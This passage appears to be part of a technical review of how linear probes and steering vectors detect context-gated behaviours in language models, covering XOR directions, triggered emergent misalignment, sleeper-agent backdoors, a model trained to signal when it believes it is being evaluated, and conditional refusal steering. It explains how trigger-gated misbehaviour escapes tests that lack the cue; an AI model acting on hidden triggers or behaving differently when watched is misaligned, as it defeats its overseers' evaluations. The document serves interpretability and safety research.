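*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) uses a toy model to show how XOR can become readable in a network that wasn't trained to compute it. Newgas trained a small network with 100 on-off inputs to detect, for every pair, whether both were on. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, so each neuron had to help detect many pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* had already constructed a one-layer network that does this approximately. In Newgas's trained network, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, so there are four kinds of neuron for any pair of inputs. The table shows their approximate outputs, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

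| Inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | B1 + B2 − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| First on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first sum is the "both on" signal that the network learned to produce. The second is above zero only when exactly one input is on, so it is an XOR, and a linear probe can compute it just as easily as the first. In this example, reading XOR at full strength takes weights about twice as large as reading one input does. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so it would favour the basic feature, which may partly explain why probes generalise. However, Newgas trained the network on conjunctions, and nobody has found a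 reason for LLaMA-2-13B to combine "Alice" with "not".

It isn't clear how general Marks's result is. In an informal replication on an unreleased model, another researcher replaced the city statements with positive and negative Amazon reviews. Linear probes classified the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR, which is possible even if the model doesn't represent the interaction between them. In the very small Pythia-70M, XOR probes reportedly beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

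*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that, at every layer tested in two slightly larger Pythia models, a probe needed products of pairs of feature scores to read the XOR of two features. This does not contradict Marks, because the probes received only the scores of the basic features and so would have needed products whatever else the model had computed. The full activation could contain a separate XOR direction that this test would miss.

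### Truth as a combination

The XOR direction for truth and negation is much stronger. *Truth is Universal* models the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction is t_G. The product τ·p is +1 when the two signs match and −1 when they differ, so t_P is an XOR direction, up to sign.

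Vicidomini's general and reversing directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B are a pair of this kind, and similar pairs appeared in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third direction of comparable size, and neither did translating statements into German. So one interaction accounts for most of the effect of context for these statements, although other kinds of statement might need more than one.

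For statements about cities, τ·p indicates whether the city and country match. Truth, negation and this match are each the XOR of the other two (up to sign), so the algebra doesn't determine which one the model computes from the others. If the model represents the match first, as the layer-by-layer results from Poulis and colleagues suggest, it derives truth from the match and negation. The combination of two features that a researcher has labelled separately may therefore be a basic feature for the model.

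Separating the two directions may also help a probe to generalise. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* combines the score along t_G with a second score that indicates whether the statement is negated, so it can adjust its threshold to the context. The training data contained only simple factual statements, while the test data were 104 clear lies and truthful answers that Llama-3-8B gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. The classifier got 94% right, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90.5% for a plain difference of means, so most of the improvement over logistic regression did not require separate directions.

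### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Negation changes the statement itself, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found similar reversals when only the preceding conversation changed. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they fitted a "factuality" direction to the activations at "Yes" and "No" answers to simple questions. They then added a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave some reversed answers. After that, false answers scored as more factual than true ones, and an "ethics" direction also reversed.

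They suspected that the first direction tracked the appropriate answer, which is usually also the true one. They therefore fitted a new direction to examples both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that only a signal common to both would work. Despite this training, the new direction still reversed in other conversations, including one where the model discussed its own consciousness and another where it came to describe itself as a god. The scores reversed for answers to questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for answers to general science questions.

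The reversal depended on the combination of the conversation and the question. It also appeared when the researchers replayed a transcript written by a different model, but it was much weaker when the context was clearly labelled science fiction. Steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues. If so, the direction may have represented something like "what this speaker would assert" throughout, and "factuality" would be the wrong name for it. Alternatively, the model's representation of what is true may have changed. Both explanations fit the reversals, and in either case a fixed probe for factual answers would give misleading scores.

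### Combinations with shared parts

Even if each combination of features has its own direction, those directions may have parts in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the whole board from the model's activations with 99% accuracy if they label pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. This label is an XOR of the piece's colour (black or white) and whose turn it is, so here too the model's basic feature is a combination of more obvious features.

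There are 64 squares, and each can hold the current player's piece, an opponent's piece or nothing, so ordinary probes need 192 directions. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square a vector r and each of the three states a vector f. A tensor product combines two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Their probe turns the activation h into a matrix B(h) and scores each combination of square and state as

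score = rᵀ·B(h)·f

For a given square and state, this is still a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the probe is linear in the activation. The multiplication only determines the weights. The probe uses the same three state vectors for every square and the same 64 square vectors for every state.

This probe matched the 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, while a standard compression of the 192 separate directions to the same size reached only 85%. Neighbouring squares tended to have similar vectors, much more so than in two control probes. Editing the board state through either the probe or the ordinary linear directions changed the model's predicted moves correctly almost every time. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself uses tensor products. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) extends the approach to sentences, building linear probes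 for subject, verb and object from the same kind of product.

If behaviours had this structure, a researcher could build a direction for flattering experts from one vector for flattery and one for experts, without collecting examples of the two together. The Othello result doesn't show that this would work, because the probe's training data included all the combinations.

### Features that a linear probe cannot read

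A linear probe can also fail on a feature that has its own direction. Because only a few features are present at a time, models can represent more features than an activation has entries, using directions that overlap. This is called superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation, in which each feature adds its own direction to the activation, from linear access, in which a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover the feature.

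In one example, 100 of a million possible features are present at once. A nonlinear method would need about 920 entries per activation to recover the features, and a linear one about 20,000. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. The formulas behind these figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate the size of the gap but not an exact threshold. The figures also apply to recovering all the features, whereas a probe usually targets one.

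A linear probe can fail on new combinations of features. For example, when three features share two dimensions and two are present at a time, a probe for the first feature may work on training data that pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but fail when the first appears with the third. In larger simulations with up to 500 features, the linear probe was 83% accurate on new combinations. A method that estimated the feature directions, then searched for the few features that best explained each activation, was 92% accurate.

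Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this failure only in artificial data. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the same two methods averaged 95.6% and 95.8%, but those tests did not hold out any combinations. They note that no public benchmark for natural language holds out combinations.

Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a longer list of mostly inactive features, did not solve the problem either. In the published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the autoencoder's fixed method of inferring which features are present. In the current version of the paper, they attribute it to inaccurate feature directions, which better inference cannot repair.

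### Interactions between words and their contexts

Ordinary words provide the most direct measurements of how large interactions are. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, so Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split its average activation in each role into four parts:

average for word i in class c = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction

The interaction is the part of the representation of "walk" as a verb that the general effects of "walk" and of verbs don't explain. This extends the two-by-two test to many words. To keep noise from counting as an interaction, each part was estimated separately on two halves of the data, and the agreement between the estimates was measured.

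They studied six small models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The interaction made up less than 1% of this structure at the input and grew through the layers. It peaked at 10% to 24% for nouns and verbs, depending on the model, and at 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. For nouns and verbs, it was larger than the class effect. After removing the shared noun–verb direction in the largest Pythia model, they could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time with a probe fitted to that word.

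The same researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which the effects of word and class simply added up. Networks with a nonlinearity still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The interaction was tiny, typically about half a percent of the structure in the widest networks. An interaction can therefore appear even when the training data contains none, but its size may help distinguish such by-products from interactions that the data requires.

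LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, studied the effect of a whole context by putting the same text before the names of 80 objects and comparing the final-layer activations for objects that the model accepted and rejected. One text mentioned Bob, who "rode a desert animal in Egypt", and others asked whether the object could be found in the desert or the ocean. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for the Bob text was almost perpendicular to the desert direction, with a cosine of −0.04. In Gemma-2-9B, the two directions overlapped considerably, with a cosine of 0.47.

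So on Llama, a whole context can produce a direction quite different from that of a concept it mentions. But Llama's desert and ocean directions had a cosine of 0.43, even though the two places contain very different things, so the wording of the question probably affects the directions too. The desert direction also separated "camel" from "lizard", a distinction that was meant to come from the Bob text.

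Another of their measurements is more informative about interactions. They averaged the shift that each text caused and added this average to the activations of the objects alone. If the effects of text and object simply added up, the result would match the real activations exactly. For the Bob text, the average remaining error was 69% of the original distance on Llama and 59% on Gemma. For a text asking whether a prompt was malicious, it was 97% and 90%. Much of this interaction may be mundane, because the model is about to start a free reply when given only "camel", but is about to answer yes or no after the question.

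### From facts and words to behaviours

Shuffling the context labels gives a baseline for the interaction expected from noise. Exceeding that baseline is not enough to establish a gated behaviour, because these results show that features with no meaningful connection can interact too. A better baseline would be the interactions between a user's claim of expertise and several traits that do not depend on it, such as whether the reply uses bullet points. If the claim's interaction with flattery is no larger than these, it is weak evidence that the model reserves flattery for users who claim expertise.

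The generalisation argument also applies to behaviours, because it doesn't depend on what a and b stand for. A flattery probe trained only on ordinary users may therefore fail on experts. How badly it fails depends on the relative strength of the XOR direction. The evidence from facts is mixed. The XOR was faint for "Alice" and "not" but strong for truth and negation, and neither result provides a good estimate for flattery.

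Most of these experiments also read a feature at a single token, whereas a behaviour such as flattery develops over a whole reply. When LeVi and colleagues steered with each of their three object directions at a suitable strength, the model's answer changed from "no" to "yes" for at least 11 of 12 unrelated objects, such as a piano. The same directions had little effect on open-ended replies about such objects. A direction that controls a yes-or-no judgement may therefore fail to control a behaviour in the same context.

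The conversation experiments come closest to gated behaviours, because a few turns of dialogue reversed what a direction appeared to represent. Even in these experiments, the researchers had to infer from the reversals what the model was responding to. With models trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present, researchers already know the condition.

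## Conditional behaviours trained into models

Researchers who train a gate into a model can add or remove its condition, then check whether they can find the gate with a probe or a steering vector. However, a gate produced by brief fine-tuning on a small dataset may differ from one that develops in ordinary training. The most realistic examples are gates that nobody intended to create.

### Conditional misalignment

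Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the misbehaviour could still appear under certain conditions even when mixing in harmless data seemed to have prevented it.

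Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. One in five was for a fish dish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model eight open questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, 100 times each. The ordinary versions never produced a misaligned answer. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The model did as well on a standard test of truthfulness as it had before fine-tuning.

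The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models rarely gave misaligned answers to standard questions. The researchers then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, although the questions were unrelated to programming. This raised the misalignment rate to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 in models trained on only 20% insecure code. The same instruction produced no misaligned answers from GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned.

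Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python instruction, which was still about ten times the rate without that instruction.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that excuses the bad behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from its training data to answer as Hitler when a prompt asked for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time in that format. Most models trained with inoculation almost never did, but they nearly always did when the inoculation instruction was present again. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. This gate needed both the format and something resembling the instruction, and it responded partly to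 shared wording. Results varied a lot between training runs.

### Why tests without the cue miss it

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Harmless data counteracts the general shift because it penalises misbehaviour in ordinary contexts. But none of the harmless recipes contained fish, so the data did not discourage misbehaviour when fish came up. In a test without the cue, the context feature c is zero, so the interaction contributes nothing to the result.

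Asking more questions of the same kind helps very little. If one test question in 1,000 was about the sea, and the model misbehaved on 8.7% of those, a tester would see about one misaligned answer per 11,500 questions. A tester who knew about the fish recipes could find the problem in minutes, but developers rarely know which part of their training data is bad.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) shows that models can learn to largely confine misalignment to a trigger without any harmless training examples. Saxena trained three models on data in which every example contained harmful medical advice and an instruction to answer inside a pair of tags. "Always misbehave" fitted this data as well as "misbehave when asked for tags", but the models learned something close to the second rule. They gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time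 with the instruction and 0.0–1.0% without it. When Saxena left the instruction out of training, the same harmful data produced misalignment on 9.5–23.5% of ordinary questions.

The gate was less reliable for financial advice, where the models misbehaved on 6–16% of questions without the instruction. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the effect in one model, from 21.8% to 10–11%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the instruction's meaning, but every rewording still named the same tags. Either way, bad data that shares a recognisable feature can apparently create a gate by itself.

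These results come from outputs alone, so they are compatible with several internal arrangements.

### Where a trigger acts

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined the internals of three open models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during the original training. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers gave each model an English passage followed by a fake trigger. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of a continuation in the target language. They used a similar method, comparing foreign passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

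Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten language heads. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. So these models seem to detect the trigger first and then use much of the same mechanism they normally use to choose a language.

This best fits the first of the four encodings, at least in later layers, where the activation holds the trigger and the output language as separate features and the ordinary language direction accounts for most of the effect. But the overlap is only partial, and the remaining heads may carry information specific to the trigger. Language is also a basic feature that any multilingual model must represent, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way.

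The interaction is easier to see in *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026). Ramjee trained a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, to give immoral answers only when the prompt contained both of two made-up tokens. This version reasons by feeding its activations back in as input instead of writing its reasoning in words. At least 91.7% of its answers were moral when the prompt contained neither token or only one, compared with 12.4% when it contained both.

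Ramjee trained a linear probe at each of six reasoning steps to detect the first token's effect, using only prompts that contained the second token, and tested it on prompts that did not. This is close to the two-by-two test, because the probe should transfer if the first token shifts activations the same way whether or not the second is present. The probe at the first step classified 89.4% of the new prompts correctly. The probe at the sixth step classified only 58.3% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, although it still scored 88.7% on prompts with the second token.

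The two features therefore seem to combine almost additively at first and interact more as the model approaches its answer, which again matches the first encoding. Ramjee interprets the early probe as a detector of misaligned reasoning. The probe could also be detecting the first token, which appeared in every positive example, but that would not explain why transfer gets worse from step to step.

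### Shifts in the question

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour conditional by changing how a model represents certain questions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as choosing breeding animals by sex. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from 0.6–3.4%, while their rate on general misalignment questions stayed below 2%. The behaviour was conditional, but it also appeared on questions about people that were phrased like the ones about animals.

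To find the cause, Bakman and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the activations at the last token of each training question, and averaged the changes at each layer. They then added these averages to the original model's activations while it read the test questions, but not while it answered. The model gave misaligned answers considerably more often than when they added a random vector. A fixed shift in how the model represented the question was therefore enough to bring out the behaviour without the fine-tuned weights.

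Fine-tuning had also shifted the test questions in directions similar to those for the training questions, with much greater similarity than for unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate to high overlap of the same kind in emergent misalignment. The gate may therefore lie in which questions the new weights shift, while later layers respond to the shift in the same way whatever the question. In the later layers, this would again look like the first encoding. Adding the shift to unrelated questions would test this. If the gate lies entirely in which questions are shifted, the model should give misaligned answers to these questions too.

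In a second result, Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of three subjects (gender equality, privacy and physical safety), and the three were nearly perpendicular. This does not show that a single behaviour changes direction with the context, because each subject involved its own behaviour, such as favouring one sex or keeping data that should be deleted. Different behaviours would be expected to have different directions.

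There is also indirect evidence that gated and ungated misalignment are separate. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. If conditional misalignment resembles the narrow kind, it may have its own direction, as in the second and third encodings, and a vector for general misalignment could miss it. However, the comparison is imperfect because narrow misalignment stays within one subject, whereas a fishing or Python cue triggers misbehaviour on many.

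### A marker for being tested

The gates described so far depend on something visible in the prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to build one that depends on the model's own judgement. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated.

They first fine-tuned Qwen on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing the X100 series, a fictional family of models that follows this rule. The model learned the rule but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. In a second stage, they trained it on pairs of answers to prefer versions from which another model had removed any mention of evaluation or the marker. They also included pairs that rewarded the marker on benchmark questions and penalised it in ordinary conversations. For most tests, they included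 an instruction saying that the model belonged to the X100 series.

The researchers computed the steering vector from the original Qwen, before it was trained on the marker. The vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that described an evaluation and on prompts that described real use. They added it at six layers, at the strength that worked best without harming performance. The table shows how often the marker appeared in four of their datasets.

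| Marker rate (%) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real conversations (WildChat) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.0 | 14.8 | 63.2 | 99.7 |
| Prompt: this is an evaluation | 94.3 | 62.1 | 83.3 | 99.9 |
| Vector towards evaluation | 40.8 | 37.5 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| Prompt: this is not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt: this is real deployment | 3.3 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 98.3 |
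| Vector towards deployment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 90.6 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompting moves the marker more than the vector does, which is true of the prompts that mention evaluation. But the vector suppressed the marker more than the deployment prompt did on all 14 datasets where they compared the two. They point out that a deployed model can still be being evaluated, so the deployment prompt doesn't contradict what the model may have inferred from the question.

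Without steering, the marker appears on nearly every exam question but on few harmful requests, even though the original Qwen more often remarked that harmful requests might be tests of its behaviour. The trained gate therefore responds mostly to questions that look like exam questions, though an explicit statement in the prompt can override this.

The vector's effect is roughly what a sum with a soft threshold would produce. Steering towards deployment cut the odds of a marker about thirtyfold both on exam questions, where the marker rate fell from 99.7% to 90.6%, and on harmful requests, where it fell from 5.0% to 0.2%. The vector may push every prompt by a similar amount, and its effect may look weaker on exam questions because they start much further above the threshold. The odds fell only about threefold on the puzzles, but these prompts form two groups, distinguished by their opening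 word, one of which almost always produces the marker and the other almost never. Many of them may start too far from the threshold for the vector to change the output. The first encoding fits these numbers, although marker rates alone cannot establish it.

Predicting the marker was harder than controlling it. Donnelly and colleagues measured prediction with the AUC, the probability that a prompt which leads to a marker scores higher than one which does not. Just before the model began to reason, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four datasets, where chance is 0.5. The direction that steered best had a median AUC of 0.49. A direction can therefore influence a gated behaviour without predicting when it will occur. One possible reason is that the steering direction represents being told about an evaluation, while the model usually infers an evaluation from the question's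 format.

The poor probe results are not evidence for the fourth encoding, a product with no axis of its own. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately fitted every probe to the original model, so none was trained on the marker. A linear probe trained on the marker might do much better.

### Testing a direction that comes from a description

Persona vectors are computed from a trait's description, without any trigger, so testing whether they still work on a gated behaviour helps show how general the behaviour's direction is. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer health questions maliciously after a trigger and normally without one, using 500 examples of each. They then measured how far the model's activations pointed along an "evil" persona vector as it answered.

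The measurements stayed near their baseline without the trigger but rose sharply with it, especially for the answers a judge model rated most evil. The trigger therefore seems to activate a general feature that the description also identifies, as expected under the first encoding.

This result calls for caution because the activations came from the answers, so the vector may have been responding to malicious text that the model had already written, whatever caused the model to write it. Also, one of the triggers that Su and colleagues list, "persona: evil", names the trait. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they did not steer with the vector.

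An older experiment avoids the first problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave dangerously when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. They built a direction from generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of the prompt, before any answer. According to Ramjee, it identified the backdoor behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. But this experiment also tested reading rather than steering, and the marker model shows that success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

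Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, steered models with trained triggers, using the direction of a probe for misaligned behaviour in general. Across six gated behaviours, adding the direction to prompts without a trigger produced the behaviour 41–100% of the time. Subtracting it when the trigger was present reduced the behaviour by only 1–44%. The trigger may act through a separate mechanism, as in the second encoding, so removing the general direction would leave part of the behaviour intact.

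Less interesting explanations are also possible. The probe's direction may have been imprecise, since some individual sparse autoencoder features suppressed particular behaviours almost completely. Two of the highest rates on prompts without a trigger came from versions of a task where the target was a wrong sentiment label, and a vector could score well on these just by pushing the model towards that label.

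None of these studies steers a gated model with a vector made from a trait description. A good test would need an open model, a trigger unrelated to the trait, and training that includes near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but should get a normal answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) provides a suitable model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to slant answers in favour of redistribution only when a user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The paper's measure of unusual activations was 7.0 standard deviations above normal for the full trigger and 3.7 for near misses, so a detector could easily mistake one for the other.

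The researcher would compute the trait vector without the trigger, both before and after training the gate. To separate the trigger's effect from the text's, they would run the two-by-two test on identical answers with and without the trigger, even though the model would rarely write some of those answers. Measurements at the end of the prompt would show whether the vector detects the behaviour before it begins.

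Subtracting the trait vector would have to stop the behaviour when the trigger is present, and adding it would have to produce the behaviour when the trigger is absent. Its effects could be compared with those of a random vector and a vector computed from triggered and untriggered prompts. If the trait vector suppresses the triggered behaviour as well as the vector computed from those prompts does, the gated behaviour probably uses the trait's general direction. If it suppresses the trait when an instruction elicits it but not when the trigger does, the gated behaviour probably has its own direction.

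## Switching a steering vector on and off with a condition vector

The best-known way to gate a steering vector from outside the model is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. CAST uses a condition vector to detect a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector to produce refusal. Ordinary code adds the behaviour vector only when the prompt matches the condition.

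### Building the two vectors

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For refusal, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", from the public Alpaca dataset. They followed each instruction with the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). With 100 openings of each kind, this gave 10,000 pairs. For the harmful condition, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful requests with random Alpaca instructions.

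They recorded activations at every layer, but averaged them over different tokens for the two vectors. For the refusal vector, they averaged over only the opening of the answer, which is the only part that differs within a pair. For the condition vector, they averaged over the whole prompt, since any part of a request might make it harmful. They note that the last token may work better for long prompts, because an average over all tokens can reflect differences in length.

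Averaging over the whole prompt works better for detecting a topic than for detecting a brief cue. If a user writes "I am a professor" above a 1,000-token essay, those words make up less than 1% of the average. Attention can carry the information to later tokens, but a condition vector for claims of expertise would probably work better if it were checked at the end of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues then subtracted the overall mean from every activation and took the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. If two equally large groups have averages a distance d apart, the gap contributes d²/4 to the variance along the line between them. The first component therefore captures the difference between the groups only if that gap outweighs other variation, for example in topic. This is likely for harmful requests and ordinary instructions, which differ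 in many ways, but less likely for a subtle condition, such as the faint XORs in Marks's experiment. Using the difference between the groups' means avoids this problem.

### Choosing where to check

The check needs a layer, a threshold θ and a comparison direction (whether the gate fires above or below θ). A grid search tries many combinations on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that trigger the gate and the share of triggering prompts that are harmful. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength for the behaviour vector by hand.

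The settings differ greatly between models, so an engineer has to repeat the search for each new one. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, the gate fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Zephyr, a model of similar size, it fires when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558.

The check happens once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate fires, the code adds the behaviour vector on every later pass too, so it affects every token of the answer. The update is

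h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

Here c is the condition vector, v is the behaviour vector and α is the strength. proj_c h is the component of h along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The gate f equals 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The formula uses h throughout, but in practice the similarity is computed at an earlier layer than those the behaviour vector changes. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the refusal vectors are added at layers 15 and 17 to 24.

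### What the similarity measures

The component of h along c is

proj_c h = ((c·h) / |c|²)·c

Its dot product with h is (c·h)²/|c|², and its length is |c·h|/|c|. The cosine similarity between h and this component is therefore

sim(h, proj_c h) = ((c·h)² / |c|²) / (|h|·|c·h| / |c|) = |c·h| / (|h|·|c|) = |cos(h, c)|

The result is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so an activation that points partly along c gets the same score as one that points equally far in the opposite direction.

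For example, let c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, and suppose the gate fires when the similarity is above 0.5. All three activations in the table have length 5.

| Activation h | Similarity | Gate | Result h' |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3/5 = 0.6 | Fires | (3, 6) |
| (1.4, 4.8) | 1.4/5 = 0.28 | Does not fire | (1.4, 4.8) |
| (−3, 4) | 3/5 = 0.6 | Fires | (−3, 6) |

In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh to each entry of the projection before computing the similarity. Tanh compresses large numbers but hardly changes small ones (tanh 0.1 is about 0.0997), so the similarity is close to the absolute cosine if the projection is spread over thousands of small entries.

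The gate can still work without the sign, because the formula applies the check to activations that have not been centred. Centring would put harmful and harmless prompts on opposite sides of zero, where their absolute values might not distinguish them. Suppose that all activations share an offset of 5 along c, and that harmful prompts add 2 to it while harmless prompts subtract 2. The components are then 7 and 3, so the gate should fire above a threshold. If the offset is −5, the components are −3 and −7, and their absolute values are 3 and 7, so the gate should fire below a threshold. If there is no offset, both absolute values are 2 and no threshold works. The effect of the offset's sign probably explains why the best comparison direction varies between models and layers.

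### Refusing only harmful prompts

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, gated |
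|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

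The refusal vector made most of the models nearly useless when it was applied without a gate. With a gate, the models refused few harmless prompts and kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful ones. The result for NeuralDaredevil is notable because its developer had deliberately removed its tendency to refuse.

The refusal rates also give a rough estimate of how often the gate fired. If Hermes 2 Pro refuses at the always-on rate when the gate fires and at the unsteered rate when it does not, the gated rates imply that the gate fired on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones.

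That false-alarm rate matters more in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones. The gate would fire on about 81 of those and on about 1,500 harmless prompts, so about 95% of the prompts that trigger it would be harmless. The F1 score doesn't reflect this problem when half of the training prompts are harmful. *REINS* (2026), whose gate compares sparse autoencoder features, handles the problem more directly by having an engineer limit the share of harmless prompts that may trigger the gate. The engineer then chooses the threshold that catches the most harmful prompts within that limit.

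The test was also fairly easy. A typical example paired a request for misogynistic insults with a question about which continent Tunisia is in, so a gate could do well by detecting offensive subject matter without detecting harmful intent. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) found that CAST made four newer models more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

The method of counting refusals may also have inflated some rates. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or it contained any phrase from a list that included "violence", "illegal" and "consequences". A model could comply with a harmful request and still use one of these words. Such miscounts would also affect the unsteered rates, so they are unlikely to explain the large increases.

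### Combining and reversing conditions

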